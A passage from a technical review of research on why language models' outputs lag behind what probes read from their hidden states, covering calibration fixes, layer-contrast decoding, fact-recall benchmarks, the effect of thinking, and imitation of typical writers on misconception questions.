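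The correction shows that the second drop was recoverable. It adds a constant to each answer's score, the same for every question. Only the differences between the constants matter, so the researchers fixed one at zero and fitted the other two so that the three answers came out equally often on a set of unlabelled puzzles. In one example, the right answer was "true", but the string scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown", which made "unknown" about 11 times as probable as "true". Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" changed the scores to −2.64, −4.63 and −3.49, so "true" scored highest.

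Before the correction, the model chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 reworded puzzles. Afterwards it was right on 60.2%, slightly more than with the uncorrected label scores. The string scores therefore still contained at least as much information about the answers as the label scores had shown. Fitting the correction on only 25 unlabelled puzzles gave 58.0%. Answer length did not cause the collapse to "unknown", which persisted when the researchers averaged the score over tokens or used answer words with equal numbers of tokens.

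A correction could look useful just by balancing the answers, without responding to individual questions. To test for this, Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected answers among the questions, keeping the number of each answer the same. If the correction only balanced the answers, the shuffled answers would be right just as often. They ran the test on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in ordinary English, using only the questions that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong. The corrected model was right on 65.1% of these, 30.5 points above the shuffled answers, so the string scores did carry information about individual questions.

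The first drop, at the unembedding, is harder to interpret because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled puzzles and the label scores were not. Ravulapalli and Chadha's small example showed that scores can contain the right answer even when the highest-scoring label is wrong. Telling lost information from a misplaced threshold would require applying the same kind of correction to the label scores, or training a classifier on them. Part of the probe's 97.2% may come from wording, since a word-counting classifier reached 64.0% on the familiar puzzles but only 38.1% on the reworded ones.

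The reworded puzzles are therefore the safer basis for dividing the gap. On these puzzles, the probe scored 49.7 points above the raw string score, and two constants recovered 26.9 of those points, or 54%, compared with 78% in the YES/NO experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap includes distortions that differ from question to question, which no constant can remove.

The correction's effect also depends on the model. On ProofWriter it raised OLMo-2-1B from 36.2% to 56.6% and Llama-3.1-8B from 33.3% to 47.7%, but it had no reliable effect on two Pythia models. A probe on Pythia-12B reached about 65% on the same benchmark. This looks like what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment, though the probe's labelled training could explain some of it. The method also requires knowing how often each answer should occur, which was easy to get right here because all the test sets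 were balanced.

### Losses before the unembedding

In some models, the signal for the correct answer and the signal for the answer the model will give seem to separate in earlier layers. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the same hidden states. One predicted the correct option, and the other predicted the option the model would choose. Each probe's weights define a set of directions, or subspace, in the space of hidden states. If the model always chose the option the first probe identified as correct, the two subspaces would largely coincide.

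The two subspaces did not align. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the average angle between them was 60 to 80 degrees, and in later layers it approached 90 degrees, about what two random subspaces would give. By another measure, the hidden states still looked partly alike when projected onto the two subspaces, so the signals are not wholly independent. Across eight benchmarks, larger angles went with larger gaps. The correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though with so few benchmarks the Qwen figure could be due to chance.

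The gap depended heavily on the type of question. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong, the probe for the correct option beat the models by about 20 points. On BBQ-Age, a test of bias, it beat Llama by 29.3 points. On four sets of knowledge questions, covering science, social science and medicine, its lead ranged from −0.6 to 0.2 points in both models. So when a test supplies the right answer as an option, a probe seems to have little factual knowledge left to recover. These are exam-style questions, and the result might differ for the more obscure facts in *Inside-Out*.

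Calibration may explain much of the BBQ result. The correct answer to about half of the questions is "undetermined" because the text doesn't contain the answer, and Llama chose this option much less often than it should have. The probe learned from labelled examples that the option is common. Adding a fixed bonus to Llama's score for "undetermined" might have closed much of the gap, but Park and colleagues did not include this comparison.

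Their own remedy, called KAPPA, shifts the hidden state while the model runs. It makes the smallest change that sets the second probe's scores equal to the first probe's. Leaving out the constants, the new state is

*h′* = *h* + *P*(*P*ᵀ*P*)⁻¹(*K*ᵀ*h* − *P*ᵀ*h*),

where the columns of *K* are the weights of the probe for the correct option and those of *P* are the weights of the probe for the model's choice. The term in the last brackets is the disagreement between the two probes, and the rest converts it into a change in the hidden state.

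On TruthfulQA, KAPPA raised Llama from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. It raised Qwen only from 58.8% to 64.1%, far short of the probe's 80.1%. At the layers where KAPPA acts, the subspace for the model's choice is still at 65 to 70 degrees to the unembedding directions for the option symbols. The intervention therefore works through the later layers and does more than add to the final scores. Because KAPPA writes the probe's answer into the model, a higher score shows that later layers can act on that answer, but not that the model originally erred by ignoring it.

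*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation when the answer was in the prompt. The prompts set one key to a word such as "apple", added filler text, set a second key to another word, and asked for the first key's word. The paper distinguishes gating errors, in which the model outputs something other than one of about 50 candidate words, from binding errors, in which it outputs the wrong candidate.

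With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 20.0% of trials. Restricting it to the candidate words raised this only to 25.5%, so format was a small part of the problem. On the binding errors, a probe on the final layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for guessing. Adding a constant to each word's score would not fix these errors, because the competing word changes between questions.

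To locate the fault, Karim and colleagues copied internal values from correct runs into incorrect ones. The late attention layers, which bring in information from earlier positions, restored the right word. The late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, pushed the output towards the wrong one. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right pairing every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. But the probe's accuracy on binding errors had already dropped to 39.0% at 512 tokens, so the hidden state held less usable information over longer distances. Some of the improvement must therefore come from supplying the information again.

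The binding test by Ravulapalli and Chadha, in which each prompt paired names with tasks, also points to changes before the unembedding. In the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a probe at the best layer was 31.7 percentage points more accurate than one at the final layer. Between those layers, the information may have disappeared or only become harder for a linear probe to read. Small changes to the output scores could have corrected few of the errors, because the right task ranked second in only 43 of the 193 errors in their held-out test. In most of the others, at least two wrong tasks scored higher.

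### Contrasting layers

If the right answer becomes more probable in the later layers but doesn't become the top prediction, comparing layers should raise its rank. This is the idea behind DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), a method by Chuang and colleagues that needs no training. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) explain it clearly in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*.

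At each step, DoLa applies the unembedding to an earlier layer as well as to the last one, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next token. It searches a range of earlier layers and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer. It then discards every token that the last layer rates as much less likely than its favourite, and scores each remaining token *x* by

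log(*q*ₗₐₛₜ(*x*) / *q*ₑₐᵣₗᵧ(*x*)).

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The early layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.5 and Canberra 0.05, and the last layer gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Greedy decoding would answer Sydney. DoLa divides each last-layer probability by the early-layer one and answers Canberra, whose probability rose sixfold while Sydney's stayed the same. DoLa also discards unlikely tokens, because otherwise a word could win by rising from a tiny probability to a larger but still tiny one.

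Sakai and colleagues compared DoLa with ordinary decoding on six mostly older base models. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, DoLa raised every model's score, by 1.6 points for LLaMA-33B to 9.3 points for LLaMA-7B. On FACTOR, which asks a model to pick the factually correct continuation of a passage, the gains were usually smaller, and LLaMA-65B fell from 72.1% to 70.4% on the Wikipedia questions. The researchers chose the range of layers that scored best on part of each benchmark, so part of the benefit comes from tuning.

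DoLa has done worse on newer post-trained models. Park and colleagues tested it as a comparison on two models and six benchmarks. It raised accuracy in two of the twelve cases, by 0.3 and 0.6 points, and lowered it in the other ten by up to 3.0 points. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contrast was too weak to correct wrong answers from greedy decoding. One reason is that the upper layers normally sharpen the probabilities, and stopping early skips this. If the early probabilities are nearly flat, dividing by them hardly changes the order of the tokens. *PruneCD* instead skips eight middle layers and runs the rest.

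The two comparisons differ in test format as well as in the models, so they can't show that post-training is why DoLa stopped helping. They do show that DoLa is a poor way to estimate how much of the gap arises at the output, because when it fails, the answer may be missing from the model or the chosen layer may only have given a useless contrast.

### Why a threshold cannot supply a missing name

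Nearly all these experiments give the model a fixed list of answers. Because the same few answers apply to every question and each already has a score, adjusting a threshold or adding a constant to each answer's score can change which one the model chooses. A question such as "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" has no such list. Adding a constant to the score for "Volvo Buses" would make that answer more likely for every other vehicle too. A useful correction would have to change with the question, and whoever made it would need to know the answer.

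KAPPA's results fit this limit. When Park and colleagues removed the options and let Qwen 2.5 7B write its own answers, KAPPA raised TruthfulQA accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%. It made almost no difference on BBQ-Age and slightly lowered accuracy on arithmetic word problems.

Even when the prompt lists every candidate, a model may judge each one better than it can write out the right ones. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 15 words and simple rules such as "contains a double letter". They scored the answers with F1, which is high only if a model picks most of the right words and few wrong ones. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 when the model judged one word at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when it wrote out all the matching words. The same models could write the rule as a short program almost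 perfectly. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering nearly removed its gap between judging and listing, which suggests that the gap came from a shortage of working steps, which adjusting a threshold cannot supply.

Missing candidates also help explain why the probe in *Inside-Out* gained so little when it chose among the model's own samples. For most questions, the samples did not include the reference answer.

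## How much of the gap is failure to recall stored facts?

When a model's samples never include the right answer, the model may not have stored the fact in training, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it from that question. An accuracy score can't separate these cases, but only stored facts should contribute to the probe-generation gap. If the model never stored the fact, a probe should have nothing to detect, even when researchers supply the right answer.

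### Testing for stored facts

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to separate the two cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers probably train on heavily. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. One gives the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, for the model to continue. The other gives the same passage and then asks for the bassist's name. Four more test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for Paterson, and two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. In each pair, one question is worded much like the article and the other is more conversational. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

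The models answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage questions, and as knowing the fact only if it passes all four recall questions. Calderon and colleagues never allowed thinking in the encoding test, because a model might then work out an answer it had not stored.

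They tested 13 models. For six of them, the facts divide as follows (the last column is calculated from the others):

| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded, never recalled | Share of no-thinking failures on encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.6% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 63% |
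| Gemma 3 12B | 36.2% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 14% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, though, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall about a quarter of all the facts, and GPT-5 about a third. In the Gemma family, larger models stored far more facts, but the share they stored but could not recall directly also rose, from about 14% at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 27 billion.

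The high figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't apply to the models in which researchers have measured the probe-generation gap. The three models in *Inside-Out* have 7 to 9 billion parameters, between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemmas. At that size, roughly half or more of the failures involve facts the model doesn't seem to have stored.

The definitions also make recall failures easier to find, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact but must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, its failure rate on encoded facts would halve, from about 35% to 17%. The passages, which average over 100 words, may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues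 selected facts that were hard to guess from the context.

WikiProfile's percentages are shares of errors, not of the probe-generation gap, because it doesn't use probes. They indicate how many wrong answers involve stored facts that a probe could in principle detect.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

To see whether recall failures are more common for rare facts, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A few mentions in the training data seem to be enough for a large model to store a fact but not to make it easy to recall. In a small model such as Gemma 3 4B, many of the rare facts are not encoded.

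When models had to produce the answer, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. If a model had stored only the link from the band to the bassist, it should also have had trouble picking the band from a list. The pattern held when the researchers included facts a model did not encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

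In 104 comparisons between the article-like and conversational versions of the questions, Calderon and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. So changing the direction of a question affects recall, but rephrasing it doesn't seem to, at least on average.

### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking turned 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know into known ones, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they did not encode. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

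Thinking might instead help by making a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. But luck shouldn't make a model right nearly every time, and thinking raised the share of questions that these models answered consistently well. The Gemma 3 models, which Calderon and colleagues only prompted to reason step by step, gave a right answer at least once on more questions but became less consistent, so their gains could be mostly luck. Thinking might also let a model infer the answer from other facts rather than recalling it. The researchers can't exclude this, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. But the questions ask for single facts, which leaves little to infer.

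In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found a similar gain in an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. It answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly when they forced it to skip its thinking, and 60.1% when they didn't. The gain was less than one percentage point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Forcing a model to skip a step it learned to take may lower its score, so the 15 points could overstate how much thinking adds.

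### Splitting the gain into computation and content

Thinking could help recall in two ways. The model runs all its layers for every token, so more text means more computation before the answer. The text may also contain facts that help the model recall the answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues separated these effects by replacing the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash and having the model answer again.

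Researchers first replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on 1,000 questions about the same four relations that *Inside-Out* uses. The filler contains no information about any of the questions, so the additional right answers must come from what the model had already stored.

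Some of the rise might come from the thinking mode itself, if the model's training had made it better at answering with thinking switched on. The researchers therefore added a control in which the sentence appeared only once. They also extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking switched off. Each comparison isolates one difference:

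| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Filler once, against no thinking | Mainly the mode |
| Filler at full length, against filler once | The amount of computation |
| List of facts, against filler of the same length | The content |

Full-length filler consistently beat the single sentence. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame without thinking and with the single sentence, but the right year with full-length filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as filler increased to 2,048 tokens and then declined.

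The list of facts helped more than filler of the same length, so content matters too. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When allowed to think, it listed the kings in order. Given the facts from that list as context, except the statement naming the tenth king, it answered correctly, but given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. Some facts still mentioned the right answer in another context, which could have served as a hint. Removing every fact that mentioned it reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still helped more than the filler.

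Dividing the gain between the filler and the facts is harder. With its own thinking text, the model was right about 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on the other set, in an analysis that left out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. Filler alone produced about three quarters of the gain on the first set and more than four fifths on the second. The filler's share includes any effect of the mode. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues credit the facts with most of the benefit, but they judge by whether any of up to 100 sampled answers is right. The division therefore seems to depend on whether one counts a single answer or many.

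Inventing facts while thinking makes the model more likely to answer wrongly. The researchers checked each fact in the thinking text with a web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the text were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other question set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. These differences overstate the harm, because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. A smaller difference remained when the researchers compared texts written for the same question. Keeping only the thinking texts whose facts were all true raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

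### Dividing the gain in *Inside-Out*

These experiments measure recall without a probe. The sampling experiment in *Inside-Out* connects recall to the probe-generation gap. This table breaks down its average results by model, as percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
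| Probe's choice among the samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Total gain in points | 12.4 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Share of gain from adding the answer | 73% | 79% | 80% | 77% |

The decoding rule accounts for 1.1 points of the average gain, because greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer. Another 1.4 points come from ranking the samples with the probe instead of by their probability. This part best fits the explanation that the answer is in the hidden states but is lost before the output. The remaining 8.3 points, about three quarters of the gain, depend on answers that the model did not produce in 1,000 attempts and that threshold repair could not have supplied.

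The share is similar in all three models, but the total differs. Gemma had the widest gap in K but gained only 4.9 points. A wide gap in K can produce few extra answers because only the top-ranked answer counts here.

The 8.3 points are also a small part of what the models got wrong. For 56% of the questions, none of the samples was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once it was added. That is only about one in six of the questions with no right sample. For the rest, the model may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it too faintly for a linear probe to detect.

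The one in six is unlikely to be due to luck. The study's counts work out to more than 200 different candidate answers per marriage question, so a probe ranking them at random would almost never put the right one first.

In another group of questions, the model produced the right answer at least once but the probe did not choose it. A perfect judge of the samples would have scored 44.3% on average, 20.6 points above the probe. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were guesses rather than recall.

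*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to rewarded answers, can turn a model's occasional right answers into reliable recall. The method needs the model to answer correctly now and then, so there would be nothing to reward on questions where 1,000 samples all fail. Ma and Hewitt's results fit this limit. Rewarding GPT-OSS-20B for right answers on TriviaQA raised its score there from 60.1% to 70.0%, and its score on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on, by 4.2 points. On SimpleQA, where it had been right only 3.5% of the time, it gained 0.6 points.

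### Recognising an answer against producing one

The 8.3 points count as recall failure only if ranking a supplied answer first shows that the model stored the fact in full. Recognising an answer might take less stored information than producing it. Suppose that a model has stored enough about a musician to narrow 1,000 possible record labels down to 50, with no preference among them. If it has to name the label, it will be right 2% of the time. If it has to choose among the right label and three others picked at random from the 1,000, the other three will usually fall outside its 50, and it will be right about 93% of the time. The model does worse at naming the label because it never stored enough to single it out, so the gap in this example isn't recall failure.

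Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that a similar gap appears during training. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. After every pass through the data, they tested whether the models could produce the answer and judge a proposed answer as right or wrong. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. For a time, they judged well above chance but produced almost no correct answers. The gap closed with more training in all but one small model.

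After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could judge real stock-index closing prices and basketball scores before they could state them, and the gap closed earlier for topics with more coverage.

Recognition can also be unselective. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with an updated version, the models began to produce the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model that accepts two incompatible answers is responding partly to familiarity.

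Partial knowledge makes it easy to pick out one plausible name among four, which is a serious objection to the multiple-choice evidence for reverse questions. The objection is weaker against *Inside-Out*, whose probe had to rank the right answer above every wrong one the model had generated, often hundreds. It is weakest against the passage test in WikiProfile, where the model has to write the answer itself. The uncertainty in that test is how much the passage helps.

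*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) bears on that doubt and used much smaller hints. The study gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them write the rest. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model, and plausible but wrong ones also lowered it in checks on a Llama model. Models with 70 billion parameters or more made fewer errors, but the hint corrected as large a share of their errors as it did for smaller models.

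The first token of an answer can reveal much of the rest. Someone told that a capital city begins with "Can" needs to know very little to guess Canberra. Giving the model the first token as a hint corrected about two thirds of its errors when that token had been among its five most likely, and under a third when it had ranked below 1,000th.

To separate recognition of the answer from the information the hint gives away, Sok and colleagues compared right first tokens with wrong ones that were equally probable and began the same type of answer. The models continued the right ones more confidently, even when those weren't among their own top choices. But when the models tried different first characters without the right answer to guide them, accuracy barely improved, because they still preferred their own wrong start. The models therefore had some information about the right answer that did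 not determine how they began. The fact may be stored without the question bringing it back, or it may be only partly stored, and the results fit both explanations about equally well.

### Whether the right prompt would be enough

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state, in a different context, knowledge that seems visible only to a probe. None of the three external scores in *Inside-Out* uses a context like the opening of a Wikipedia article. If such a passage led the model to produce the answer, the fact would be hard to recall from that one question but not hidden from the model's outputs.

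Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and tried paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings, none of which added any information. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the errors. For 36%, the model gave a confident wrong answer under every variation, and for the remaining 2% it sometimes expressed uncertainty.

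The 62% is compatible with the finding that rewording made no difference on WikiProfile, because the two studies measure different things. Calderon and colleagues tested whether one style of wording works better than another on average, while Kim and colleagues counted an error as recovered if any one of many attempts succeeded. Half of Gemma's recovered questions were answered correctly on no more than 17% of the paraphrases, and half of Llama's on no more than 13%. A person who didn't already know the answer would rarely have known which attempt to trust, and some successes may have been lucky guesses.

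Adding paraphrases can only reduce the share that never recovers, so the 36% is an upper limit on what prompting can't recover in these models. Methods that read internal signals detected these persistent errors better than the recoverable ones. But for the most part, those signals indicate only that the given answer is likely to be wrong, without pointing to the right one. A model's hidden states could reflect that even if the model hadn't stored the fact, so the better detection doesn't show that these models hold knowledge no prompt can reach.

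For WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues examined only models' answers, partly because they couldn't see inside the commercial models. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues never put their questions in a context like the training text. It is therefore unknown how many of the answers that the probe ranked first but the model never produced would have appeared after a suitable passage.

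## How much of the gap comes from imitating typical writers?

The opening of a Wikipedia article may help a model answer by implying a careful author, as well as by aiding recall. How a text is likely to continue depends on who is writing it. According to the imitation hypothesis, a model gives the answer that the text's likely author would give, even when its hidden states separate the true answer from the false one.

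If several kinds of writer are possible, the probability of an answer is a weighted average over them:

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(writer | question) × *P*(answer | writer, question)

Suppose someone asks a language model what happens if you smash a mirror. Based on the wording, the model assigns a 70% probability to a superstitious writer, who would answer "seven years of bad luck" 90% of the time, and a 30% probability to a careful writer, who would give that answer 10% of the time. The superstitious answer then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so greedy decoding always chooses it. If a new prompt raises the probability of a careful writer to 90%, the probability of the superstitious answer falls to 0.18, even though the model's knowledge about mirrors hasn't changed.

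The formula explains why a well-trained model can give a false answer. For imitation to cause a probe-generation gap, the hidden states must also distinguish that answer from the true one, and the formula does not guarantee that they do.

### From imitative falsehoods to personas

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is highly likely given a model's training text. It contrasted these answers with ordinary failures to learn, such as GPT-3 answering 14,812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer learning errors like this but copy popular myths more faithfully.

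The TruthfulQA benchmark has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. The largest models were generally the least truthful, but later work found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size, according to *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023).

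Odd phrasing might also cause a model to answer wrongly. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make plain trivia of the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores. Odd phrasing is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the errors, but these tests can't show that the models held the right answers. Lin and colleagues noted that researchers had no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer.

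Joshi and colleagues proposed a way a model could hold both answers. Their persona hypothesis treats each source of text, such as a news outlet or a conspiracy site, as an agent. Agents whose texts share features, such as a formal style, form a persona. A model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its hidden states and continues the text as that persona would. It can infer a truthful persona only if truthful agents' texts have something in common.

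The hypothesis was tested with a probe trained on Alpaca, an early post-trained model. The probe read only the question and predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with a peak F1 of about 65%. It beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories, so it wasn't relying on topic alone, but it may have detected which questions were hard.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before this training and 74.4% afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, however, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. They point out that the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no", so part of the large gain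 may come from a habit of denying things.

Their most direct evidence comes from a tiny model trained on arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. A label in front of each equation identified an agent, and some agents mostly used the true meanings while others mostly used the false ones. For an agent that mostly used false meanings, the model tended to give the false answer, but a probe found the true answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for an unrelated control answer.

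Imitation alone can therefore produce a probe-generation gap. But this model had an explicit label for every agent, and the two answers were equally easy to compute. A model trained on web text has to infer the author, and it may have learned the popular answer much better than the true one.

### What imitation predicts

Imitation should widen the gap on popular misconceptions and make the model confidently wrong about them. A misplaced threshold leaves the ranking of answers largely intact, but imitation gives the myth a higher score than the truth. The margin should then rank answers no better than chance, or worse, so moving the threshold won't help.

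Finally, changing the implied author should change the answer, even if the new prompt adds no information about the question. This is the most distinctive prediction, because a model that has learned popular misconceptions as fact will also be confidently wrong about them.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared an output score with a hidden-state score on four question sets. The output score, P(True), has the model judge a supplied answer, like the verification score in *Inside-Out*. For the hidden-state score, they averaged the hidden states of correct answers and of incorrect answers, then measured which average a new answer was closer to. These are the AUCs for Qwen2-7B, a post-trained open model:

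| Question set | P(True) | Hidden-state score | Lead of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.477 | 0.929 | 0.452 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.015 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.925 | 0.914 | −0.011 |

The hidden-state score beats P(True) by a wide margin only on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, as we would expect if imitation contributes to the gap. It used labelled examples on all four sets and P(True) used none, so labels in general can't explain why the wide lead appears on only one. Labels could still matter more on TruthfulQA if they teach the classifier something peculiar to that set, such as that correct answers tend to be denials.

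The transfer results strengthen that worry. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three sets, depending on the model. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on several sets together and tested them on one left out, the probe on Qwen2-7B reached an AUC of 0.905, so different kinds of question share some signal. But those averages come from the ordinary question sets, where P(True) already does well, so they don't show that the shared signal can pick out myths.

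The output on TruthfulQA is uninformative, but its AUC of 0.477 is too close to 0.5 to show that the model prefers myths to facts. In another comparison in the same paper, P(True) reached 0.64 for the same model on the same benchmark, which would reduce the hidden states' lead to about 0.30. The researchers also sampled five answers per question and found that the answers' meanings varied only slightly more when the models were wrong than when they were right.

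All these scores come from prewritten answers that the model read, so they show that Qwen2-7B has trouble rejecting a myth when asked about one, not that it would state the myth unprompted. Large gaps also appear outside misconceptions. The largest gap that Park and colleagues found for Llama was on a test of bias.

### Stories that contradict common sense

If models imitate typical writers, they should also struggle when a prompt describes a world where common sense is wrong. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested this with short stories about cause and effect, including one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models had to answer Yes or No according to the story. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe trained only on stories that agree with common sense found the right answer for at least 96.9% of the 80 items that contradict common sense. The models'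 own answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

Ding and Zhang's detailed results don't fit their conclusion that the spoken answers revert to common sense very well. A model that reverted to common sense would be right on nearly all the stories that agree with it and wrong on nearly all the others. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 53.7% of the stories that agree with common sense and 50.0% of the others.

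Other models strongly favored one word whatever the story. The right answer was Yes for 47.5% of the items, but Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-7B answered Yes every time, and Qwen2.5-32B answered Yes 18.8% of the time. This looks like the misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found.

One result looks like a confident return to common sense, but a general preference for answering No would also produce it. On a version of the test where the right answer was always Yes, Qwen2.5-7B was right 17.5% of the time and gave Yes an average probability of only 0.203. When the researchers instead asked it to choose between two causal directions, such as "A causes B" and "B causes A", it was right every time. The base model had a similar problem with Yes/No questions, scoring 31.2% on stories that contradict common sense and 38.8% on those that agree with it. If common sense caused most of the errors,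 the second score should be far higher.

The probe's accuracy also needs some discounting, because its average fell to 67.2% when Ding and Zhang trained it on one wording of the question and tested it on another. They acknowledge that the original labels partly overlap with the format of the question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* is better evidence that models lose information at the output step than that they imitate typical writers.

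### Changing the implied author

Lin and colleagues tested this early on with prompts that encouraged GPT-3 to be more or less truthful. The prompts changed how often it avoided false statements but not how often its answers were both truthful and informative. With the most helpful prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful, but only 21% were both truthful and informative, because the truthful ones included answers like "No comment". Prompts that implied a more careful writer therefore made GPT-3 more cautious but didn't get it to state more facts.

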